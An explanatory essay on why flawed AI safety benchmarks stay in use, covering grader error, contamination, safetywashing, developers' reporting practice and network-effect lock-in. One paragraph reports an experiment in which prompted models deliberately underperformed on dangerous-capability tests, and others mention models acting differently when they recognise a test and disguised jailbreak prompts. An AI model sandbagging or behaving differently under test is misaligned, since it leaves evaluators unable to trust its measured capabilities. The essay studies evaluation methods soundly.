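# Why Flawed AI Safety Tests Stay in Use, and How New Ones Replace Them

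## What are safety benchmarks and audit standards, and what counts as a flaw?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI systems on harmful behaviour, dangerous ability or a safety-relevant trait such as honesty. A common kind consists of hundreds or thousands of written requests, many of them plainly criminal, and the score is the share that a system answers unsafely. Developers publish these scores in system cards, documents reporting the tests they ran on a model at its release, and regulators have begun to rely on the scores too. Researchers have found weaknesses in many of these tests, but some stay in use for years afterwards. Whether that is due to inertia, self-interest or good sense depends largely on the weakness.

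### Benchmarks, metrics and audit standards

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. By this definition, a test set that only one laboratory uses is not a benchmark, however good it is. The metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. An audit standard is a written rule for what an examiner, inside or outside the company, must check and what counts as passing. It may prescribe a particular benchmark or leave the choice of test to the examiner.

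*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a product that comes close to containing all three. It was made by MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board members come from companies and universities. The dataset holds 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories such as violent crime and self-harm. The metric is the percentage of responses that violate the policy. A separate document, the "assessment standard", contains the policy, defines each hazard and gives human annotators instructions for borderline cases. MLCommons wrote it for annotators rather than auditors, but like an audit standard, it fixes in advance what counts as a pass.

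Academics publish test sets and compare methods on them. Developers run the public benchmarks, write private ones, and advertise the good results. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) built Inspect, a software framework for testing language models. In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has a best-practice document that leaves out red-teaming (people attacking a system to find its weak points) and tests of AI agents. Auditors mainly use benchmarks that others have made. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to play a central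 part in the algorithmic audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms.

### From shared tasks to ImageNet

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of shared testing in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers. The practice became the norm three decades later, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) attribute to funding in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. By their account, the US defence research agency DARPA had funded AI researchers who promised to solve translation or vision within a few years and fell far short, so it needed a way to measure their progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same narrowly specified problem with the same public training data, and the organisers score each entry on data the contestants have not seen. ImageNet, a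 large collection of labelled photographs, made the method famous. Contestants cut the error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and in 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, which set off the shift to deep learning.

Machine learning researchers put their test data online, where statisticians would have kept it hidden. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that this should not have worked but did, at least for ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet from scratch, models scored 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. Rankings are enough for picking the better design, but a safety decision usually depends on the scores as well. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, wants to know how often it will give a dangerous answer, not just whether it does better than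 a rival. Language models also train on huge crawls of the web, so testers no longer know which test items were in a model's training data. For this reason, NIST has gone back to hidden data, with a programme that will start with models handling both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026).

### How a safety score comes about

A safety test produces a score in four steps. Someone chooses the test items. A tester sends each item to the system and collects the response. A grader, sometimes a person but more often another language model, marks each response as safe or unsafe. The tester then combines the marks into a number or a grade.

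Suppose a tester sends 400 prompts and the system gives 20 unsafe answers, a true rate of 5%. The grader catches 60% of the unsafe answers, or 12, and never flags a safe one by mistake. The developer reports 12 in 400, or 3%, and readers of the report can't tell that the grader missed eight unsafe answers.

The general rule is short. Write *t* for the true unsafe rate, *s* for the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and *f* for the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

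*r* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*),

and anyone who knows *s* and *f* can recover the truth as *t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Here that is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with a confidence interval around it. The catch is that *s* and *f* have to come from answers that people have labelled by hand, and unsafe answers are rare. At a true rate of 5%, a hundred hand-labelled answers contain about five unsafe ones, which is very little to estimate a sensitivity from.

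Because safe answers are so much more common than unsafe ones, even a low false-alarm rate can substantially inflate the reported rate of unsafe answers. If the same grader also flags 5% of the 380 safe answers, it adds 19 false alarms to its 12 correct catches, and the reported rate rises to 7.75%. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the false alarms roughly offset the missed unsafe answers, and the developer reports the right figure by accident.

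The numbers in the example are invented but plausible. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) counted 1,535 harmful responses in 41,944 exchanges, or 3.7%. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four AI graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged safe answers. For one grader, the ratio was roughly fourteen to one in one set-up. But MLCommons tuned AILuminate's grader to let few violations through and accepted many false alarms, so the benchmark's scores probably overstate the unsafe rate. Ghosh and colleagues name grader error as the largest source of error they have observed.

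They also argue that grader errors affect AILuminate's grades less than its raw scores. Apart from the top grade, which requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, a grade depends on the ratio between a system's score and that of a reference system, and the same grader marks both. The argument holds for missed violations, because the ratio does not change if the grader misses 40% of violations in both systems. It is weaker for false alarms, which add about the same amount to both scores and so pull the ratio towards one. For example, if the reference system has a true rate of 2.5%, the true ratio for the 5% system is 2, which earns a "Fair". With the error-prone grader above, the reported rates are 7.75% and about 6.4%, so the ratio drops to 1.2 and the system gets a "Good". How much this affects real AILuminate grades depends on the real error rates, but false alarms are the most common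 kind of error its grader makes.

### Where the flaws come in

Freiesleben and Zezulka take the view from psychological testing that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and only loosely of the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only if certain assumptions hold, and a flaw is anything that makes one of them false. The same test can therefore be sound for one purpose and bad for another. ImageNet, for example, is good for ranking models but not for estimating their absolute error rates.

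Flaws in a test's items or grading rules are mostly problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. In AILuminate's category for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, annotators check whether an answer contains a disclaimer and are told not to judge whether the advice is right, so wrong medical advice passes if it carries a warning. MLCommons openly lists inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark ignores, but a buyer who sees a good grade for "specialized advice" could easily conclude more than the test supports. The choice of items can also change the result substantially. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models gave unsafe answers to between 0.93% and 3.35% of plain Chinese prompts, and to between 11.68% and 30.05% when the requests were disguised, for instance by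 hiding them in acrostics. A system card could report either result as the model's unsafe rate.

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or their answers, so the model may answer from memory. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a safety filter, a small model that screens prompts, whose developers audited their own training data. They found that 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset, overlapped with it, even though they had run a procedure to remove such overlap. A low result from their check can mean little, because the check cannot detect overlap across translations. It found 27.1% overlap for a Russian test set but 0.07% for an English translation of the same source items. The most extreme recent case involves a capability test, the programming test HumanEval. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base,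 wrote out 96% of its problems, with the reference solutions, without being given them in its prompt.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its responses can look honest without showing how it behaves in use. The best-documented form is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models did so while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones. The experiment shows that these models can underperform selectively when instructed to, but not how often models do so unprompted.

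The simplest flaw at the grading step is a wrong label. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators reviewed prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for building and testing safety filters. They agreed with the original harmful-or-safe label on 72.5% of the prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Some of those changes may be mistakes, but more than a quarter of the labels evidently depend on who did the labelling.

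Disagreement among human raters differs from labeling error because there may be no correct label. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist defended a coherent clinical approach. For example, one put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Averaging their ratings may therefore produce a score that matches none of their judgements.

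Saturation appears when the tester aggregates results. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close together near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The textbook case is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once widely used to test new methods, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. On a 400-prompt safety test, a system with one unsafe answer scores 0.25% and a system with two scores 0.5%, so a single answer makes the first nominally twice as safe as the second.

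Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* re-ran coding tests and found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 tasks from a familiar benchmark but only 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Such a drop can happen without contamination, because a developer can tune a model to a test's style without training on its items.

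### Incumbents and challengers

The incumbent is the test a field now treats as standard, and a challenger is a newer test meant to replace or supplement it. To judge a challenger, researchers need a reference criterion, which is an outcome or an older measure to check it against. Yang and colleagues, for instance, checked seven automated graders against labels that other models had produced and three experts had partly audited. They found that no grader was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms. When experts disagree as much as the psychiatrists did, it is unclear what could serve as the criterion.

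Reuel and colleagues put retirement at the end of a benchmark's life cycle. A deprecation is a public notice that people should stop using a test, or one version of it. Many tests linger without one, and two terms from outside AI help describe why. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a standard because others use it, even if they would all gain by switching together. Decoupling occurs when an organisation keeps up a public procedure for legitimacy but bases its real decisions on something else. A developer would be doing this if it published a benchmark score in every system card but used private tests to decide on releases.

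## Do flawed safety tests really persist?

Showing that flawed tests persist requires evidence that a flaw was public and that people kept using the test afterward. Researchers have documented the flaws well, but there is much less evidence on use. The available counts of which tests developers report cover about a year and include only a few cases involving safety tests.

### How well researchers have documented the flaws

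*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Oxford researchers, is the broadest review. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks cut these to 2,189, and an automated screen with GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each, covering how it defined the quality it measured, chose its items, scored the answers and supported its claims.

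Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About an eighth of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of their items from them. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

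Some of these defects do more damage than others. Readers can calculate a missing margin of error (an unsafe rate of 5% on 400 prompts is uncertain by about two percentage points either way), but nobody can repair a contested definition of "harmlessness" after the fact. The percentages that Bean and colleagues report are also approximate, since reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached an average agreement of only 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their review mostly covered capability tests. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, and they excluded tests that companies released without peer review.

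The best source on safety tests alone is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which coded 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers had already identified, with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new ways to set off a known risk, and only two look for harms nobody had predicted. A pass rate is the main or only result for 166 benchmarks (79%). Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

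A pass rate weights every failure equally and ignores how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by how often people really make such requests. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed roughly twice as often on the hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a large log of real conversations, so in real use the model can be expected to give about six times as many unsafe answers to hateful requests as to requests about self-harm.

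A fixed list of known risks is less clearly a flaw. It is a sensible way to check that an old problem has not come back, but the score is misleading when someone treats it as a measure of overall safety. That mistake is easy to make because only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they cover.

### When a safety score tracks general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many safety benchmarks largely measure how capable a model is. If that is right, a developer can raise its safety score by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

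They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on twelve capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They standardised each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most. Write *B*ᵢⱼ for the standardised score of model *i* on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ for the weight of that test. The capability score of model *i* is then

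*c*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₁₂*w*₁₂.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, flipping safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They computed the Spearman correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. The correlation is 100% if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

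| Test | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, for research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% |
| BBQ, questions with a stated answer | Comparison set for the bias questions | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
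| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Reliance on social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The choice of metric could produce the problem by itself. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The algebra explains the gap. Let *C* be the model's confidence and *p*(*C*) the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The Brier score is then the average of

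(*p*(*C*) − *C*)² + *p*(*C*)(1 − *p*(*C*)).

The left-hand part is the squared calibration error. The right-hand part shrinks as a model's accuracy nears 100%, whether or not the model is well calibrated. Dropping the right-hand part fixes the metric without changing any test items.

A high correlation can mean that a test fails to isolate the safety property, or that the property really does improve with ability. A model that knows more facts will probably repeat fewer misconceptions, so even a perfect test of truthfulness would show the same correlation. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that safety researchers should then work on something else, since larger models will solve the problem anyway. That is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort, but it means the correlation indicates whether a good score comes from safety research or general ability, not whether the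 score is wrong. As they point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a test is sound either. Their models also ranged from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and the correlations might well be weaker among leading models of similar ability.

Later studies support the general worry, but more for some tests than for others. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models behave as agents with tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models it covered, was also among the most prone to unsafe behaviour. This fits the pattern in the table, where capability correlates with scores on tests of moral or factual knowledge but mostly not with scores on tests of how a model tends to behave.

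In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that two metrics from the same benchmark can differ widely in how closely they track general capability. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, its headline metric, F1, correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The share of safe records that a model labeled correctly correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU scores.

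F1 also has a more basic problem, which is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore a model that has some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). The program's recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives the program a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that produced usable verdicts scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

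Results like this need large samples. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between the share of harmless records a model cleared on R-Judge and its safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether models comply with harmful tasks. The correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with results on capability tests than with those on tests of other safety concepts, but the difference averaged only 0.04. On refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability does not explain this trade-off. The 2024 criticism therefore applies only to some kinds of safety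 test, and the figure of "around half" depends heavily on which tests are included.

### What developers go on reporting

The most detailed count of benchmark use covers capability tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) reviewed the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and recorded 231 benchmarks, none of which addressed bias, harm or security. Developers usually report results on those topics in model cards and system cards, which the count excluded.

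Their main evidence that criticism has little effect is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in 2025. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse's estimate.

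I would expect roughly this pattern even if developers cared about the errors.

The exam was new and still gaining users. If its mentions had been spread evenly over the year, about half would have come after the review, and growing use would push that share higher. A comparison with a similar new test that nobody had criticised would be stronger evidence, as would data on whether developers who already used the exam dropped it or added a warning.

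The errors also affect the total score less than the 29% figure suggests. Chemistry makes up 7% of the exam, and biology and medicine make up 11%. Even if 29% of all those answers conflicted with published papers, that would be about 5% of the exam, and such answers are not always wrong. A developer could fairly conclude that the exam still separates strong models from weak ones. This reasoning does not apply well to safety tests, where a wrong label can cause a dangerous answer to pass.

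Baack and colleagues found a lot of variety in the benchmarks developers use, which is evidence against stubborn loyalty to particular tests. Of the benchmarks they studied, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Most (71.9%) had come out within the last three years.

The high share of recent tests could reflect rapid turnover or just growth in the number of new tests, and data from a single year cannot show which. If the number of new tests grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody ever drops one, the share from the latest three years is 1 − 1/*g*³. With growth of 53% a year, that share is 72%, almost exactly the observed figure. Use by one developer is also ambiguous evidence, because developers had wholly or partly written 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models.

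The older tests are better evidence of whether flawed tests persist. MMLU dates from 2020, and researchers have found many errors in it, including wrong answers in its answer key. It was still the tenth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. MMLU-Pro, a harder extension of it, ranked fourth but had not replaced it.

Desai and colleagues checked which of their 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Only three of the 39 safety benchmarks did. xAI reported a sycophancy test and WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, for Grok 4.1. OpenAI reported the bias test BBQ for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic reported it for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. This count leaves out public tests outside the sample and the developers' private tests.

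BBQ, a bias test from 2022, is the clearest case of a safety test that stayed in use after published criticism. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. As Desai and colleagues recount, Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that BBQ scores correlated more with reasoning than with bias. A year later, Ren and colleagues reported that scores on BBQ's other questions, where the text does state the answer, largely tracked capability. BBQ included those questions only as a comparison, yet Google DeepMind had presented results on them as a safety metric.

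Desai and colleagues then confirmed the problem on newer models, where the average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ was still the only bias benchmark in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so at least two developers relied on its accuracy score two or more years after the first warning. But the criticism applies mainly to accuracy. BBQ has a separate bias score, and scores on its ambiguous questions did not rise with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, so a developer could keep the test and report its results better.

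WMDP has a different weakness. A low score is meant to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but a model that has the knowledge can also score low by refusing to answer. When Desai and colleagues ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. If a model does know the answers, someone who finds a way around its refusals could still get them.

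### A name, a number or a type of test

"Persistence" can refer to a named test, a number in a rule, or a whole type of test, and the evidence differs for each.

Most named tests don't stay in use for long, with a few exceptions such as MMLU and BBQ. Even when a name lasts, announcements may change what they present the test as measuring. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A count of names would show that the test was still in use but miss the change in what readers were supposed to conclude from it.

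A rule can include a number based on a safety test, such as the maximum unsafe rate allowed in an audit. That number can stay in force after researchers have abandoned the test. None of these studies tracked such a number over time, so they provide no evidence for or against the claim that these numbers persist.

The case that flawed tests persist is stronger for those that send fixed prompts and report one score. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks target known risks with predetermined triggers, and most rely on pass rates. Their review covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the share of such benchmarks is falling. Newer forms are appearing, including the agent tests that Wang and colleagues examined, but AILuminate, a recent and carefully built benchmark, still follows the old format.

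Better methods can also fall out of favor. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers who first studied how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures proposed metrics that controlled for a model's general ability. Later researchers drifted back to measures that correlated more closely with ability.

A developer who replaces one refusal test graded by a language model with another may get much the same ranking of models, along with whatever errors that way of grading introduces. Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they cover the same subject or because they share a scoring format. When they distinguished three formats, both factors mattered, and format had about twice the weight of subject (0.275 against 0.138). When they only separated tests graded by a language model from all others, format had a weight of 0.526 and a shared subject no longer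 made rankings more alike.

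## Why does a user stay with a test when a better one exists?

A developer can know that a test is poor and still be worse off for dropping it. People use safety scores largely to compare systems, and they can only compare two systems if both developers report results from the same test. Economists call this a network effect, which means that a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. This effect can keep a group of honest developers using a test that all of them would like to replace.

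### Ten developers and two tests

Suppose each of ten developers reports one safety test. A developer's benefit is the quality of its test (2 for the old test, 5 for the new one) plus 1 for every other developer that reports the same test. When all ten report the old test, each gets 2 + 9 = 11. A developer that switches alone gets only 5, because it has nobody to compare itself with. If all ten switched, each would get 5 + 9 = 14.

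The gain from switching therefore depends on how many of the other nine have already switched. If *k* of them have, staying is worth 2 + (9 − *k*) and switching is worth 5 + *k*.

| Others who have switched | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 14 |

A developer breaks even when three others have moved, so it gains by switching only once at least four have. More generally, let *N* be the number of developers, *d* the new test's advantage in quality and *n* the value of each other user. Switching pays when

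*k* > ½(*N* − 1 − *d*/*n*).

A developer gains by switching alone only if the new test is better by more than 9 points. This threshold is much lower in a small group. With three developers and an advantage of 3 points, the first to switch gains immediately, because staying is worth 4 and switching alone is worth 5.

Switching costs increase the number of others who must move before a developer gains by switching. If a developer has to spend 4 points on new software and training, it gains only if at least six others move too. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes with a reading list, states more generally that staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium unless the long-run gain exceeds the cost of switching. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone, even if everyone would gain by moving together.

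Developers could switch to the better test if each knew that the others wanted it too. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, concluded that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard. If the ten developers choose in turn and nine have switched, the tenth will too, because it gets 14 by switching and only 2 by staying. The ninth can foresee this, so it switches if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, so the first can switch safely, knowing the rest will follow.

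Firms can stay with a worse option because they are unsure what the others will do, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. If the ten developers choose at the same moment, each should switch only if it thinks each of the others has more than a one-in-three chance of switching (5 + 9*p* exceeds 11 − 9*p* when *p* is above 1/3). All ten could privately prefer the new test and still keep the old one because none is confident enough that the others will switch. A few public commitments to switch might then help more than further improvements to the new test.

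Real transitions also take time, and *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) found that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses. Suppose one developer switches in each of four rounds and the other six follow in the fifth. Over the first four rounds, the earliest mover gets 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, 18 fewer in total than if everyone had stayed on the old test. A developer that waits until the fifth round gets 10, 9, 8 and 7, and loses only 10. From the fifth round on, both get 3 points more per round than they would have if everyone had stayed, so the earliest mover needs six rounds to recover its loss. Most named tests don't stay in use for long, so a developer may reasonably doubt that the new one will last until then.

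Network effects can also make a field switch tests too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. If the two qualities were swapped, the old test would be worth 5 on its own and the new one 2. If seven developers moved to the worse test anyway, each of the other three would gain by following, because staying would be worth 7 and switching 9. A new test's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

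### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the QWERTY layout owes its dominance to chance and timing. Its inventor rearranged the keys by trial and error to make the metal typebars jam less often, and by the mid-1890s better machines were removing that reason. But touch typing had arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers had built it around QWERTY. Typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices, and offices bought machines that typists could already use.

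David named three conditions for lock-in. The parts of a system must fit together, as a keyboard and a typist's training do. The system must become cheaper to use as it spreads. And people must have made investments they cannot easily reverse, such as learning a layout by touch.

He illustrates the role of chance with an urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, drawing red first raises the chance of red from 1/2 to 2/3, and drawing red again raises it to 3/4. The economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues proved that in a generalised version, where the advantage of the leading colour grows without limit, one colour's share approaches 100%. Nobody can tell beforehand which colour will dominate, and the earliest draws have the most influence.

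The first condition also occurs in machine learning. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change. These networks use much less energy than standard ones but never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on ordinary hardware.

David's claim that the market chose the wrong keyboard is much weaker than his account of how it chose. The claim depends on the rival Dvorak layout being better. As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between layouts, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. According to an *Economist* article reposted by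 the Independent Institute, the main Navy study compared just 14 typists on Dvorak with 18 on QWERTY. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* recounts that August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, apparently helped oversee the study. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about the man who ran a 1956 government study they relied on.

Experimental evidence also counts against the strong version of lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for laboratory markets where participants stayed with an inferior product and found none. However, if the participants could easily see which product was better, the experiment was close to the case in which Farrell and Saloner predict no trap. Developers choosing between safety tests usually have less information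 about which one is better.

A standard can also owe its success to historical events without being a bad one. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for the claim that particular historical events shaped QWERTY's development. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. A safety test that stays in use may likewise be no worse than its rival. To show lock-in, critics need evidence that the rival is better as well as evidence that the current test is flawed. The evidence for the rival often comes from its own designers, as it did with Dvorak.

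### Reporting both tests

Unlike a typist, who can use only one layout at a time, a developer can report two tests. Suppose a developer keeps the old test and pays *c* to run the new one as well. It gets the quality of the new test and can still compare itself with the other nine developers on the old one, so its value is 5 + 9 − *c*, counting each other developer once. If *c* is less than 3, this is more than the 11 it gets from the old test alone, even if nobody else moves. Once all ten report both tests, any of them can drop the old one without losing any comparisons.

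This removes the trap in the example, and developers can report many tests at once, as their launch announcements show. But when a test takes little effort to report, an old one can also stay in use because dropping it saves almost nothing. Similarly, makers of rival typewriters in the 1890s could cheaply offer QWERTY as an option, and doing so strengthened QWERTY's position. Developers still report MMLU alongside its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, perhaps only because dropping it would save so little. So an old test's presence in a report is poor evidence of lock-in, and it is more useful to know which result readers act on.

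By the time David was writing, the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to something close to Dvorak, but he doubted that people would use it often. Typists could now change layouts without changing machines, but they were still used to QWERTY. Safety testing has similar bottlenecks, and adding a column for a newer test to a results table does not remove them.

One reason is that a launch announcement can feature only a few results, and a buyer may remember just one. If developers have room for a single safety number, they must again choose between the tests, though the penalty is smaller than in the example because anyone who wants the other result can look it up in the system card. Familiarity makes the choice harder. A reviewer who has seen dozens of scores on the old test knows roughly what counts as a good one, but can't tell whether an unsafe rate of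 4% on a new test is excellent or terrible.

Switching tests can also make it expensive to compare new models with older ones. If twenty earlier models already have scores on the old test, someone has to run all twenty on the new test to allow the same comparisons. A developer may be able to do this for its own models, but outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has withdrawn.

Human labour is probably the largest cost of adding a safety test, even when the test needs little computing. Correcting for grader error requires hand-labelled answers, and a new test may need its own set because the grader's error rates may differ from those on the old test. If 5% of answers are truly unsafe, annotators have to label about 2,000 to find 100 unsafe ones. At two minutes an answer, that takes one person 67 hours, or 200 hours in total if three people each label every answer. Human baselines,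 which show how well people do on the same tasks, can take even longer. If three experts each spend two hours on each of 100 tasks, the baseline takes 600 hours. These figures are invented for illustration.

Orr and Kang (2024) argue in *AI as a Sport* that researchers often reuse datasets because building new ones takes so much money and time. They cite a 2021 study by Koch and colleagues, who found that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Reuse can leave a field with a test designed for something else. For example, a dataset for testing shopping recommendations became a common test of whether software can detect the sentiment of a written review.

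The model fits the bias test BBQ poorly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic reported BBQ in the 11 commercial releases that Desai and colleagues examined. With two developers on the old test, staying is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and switching is worth 5, so under the model either should have switched without waiting for the other. The model could still be right if what matters is comparison with academic papers or with a developer's own earlier AI models. But BBQ may also have stayed in use because the developers already had it set up, or because they saw no replacement that was clearly better. Network effects between developers are a more plausible explanation for a widely reported capability test like MMLU than for most safety tests.

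### How a research field adds its own lock-in

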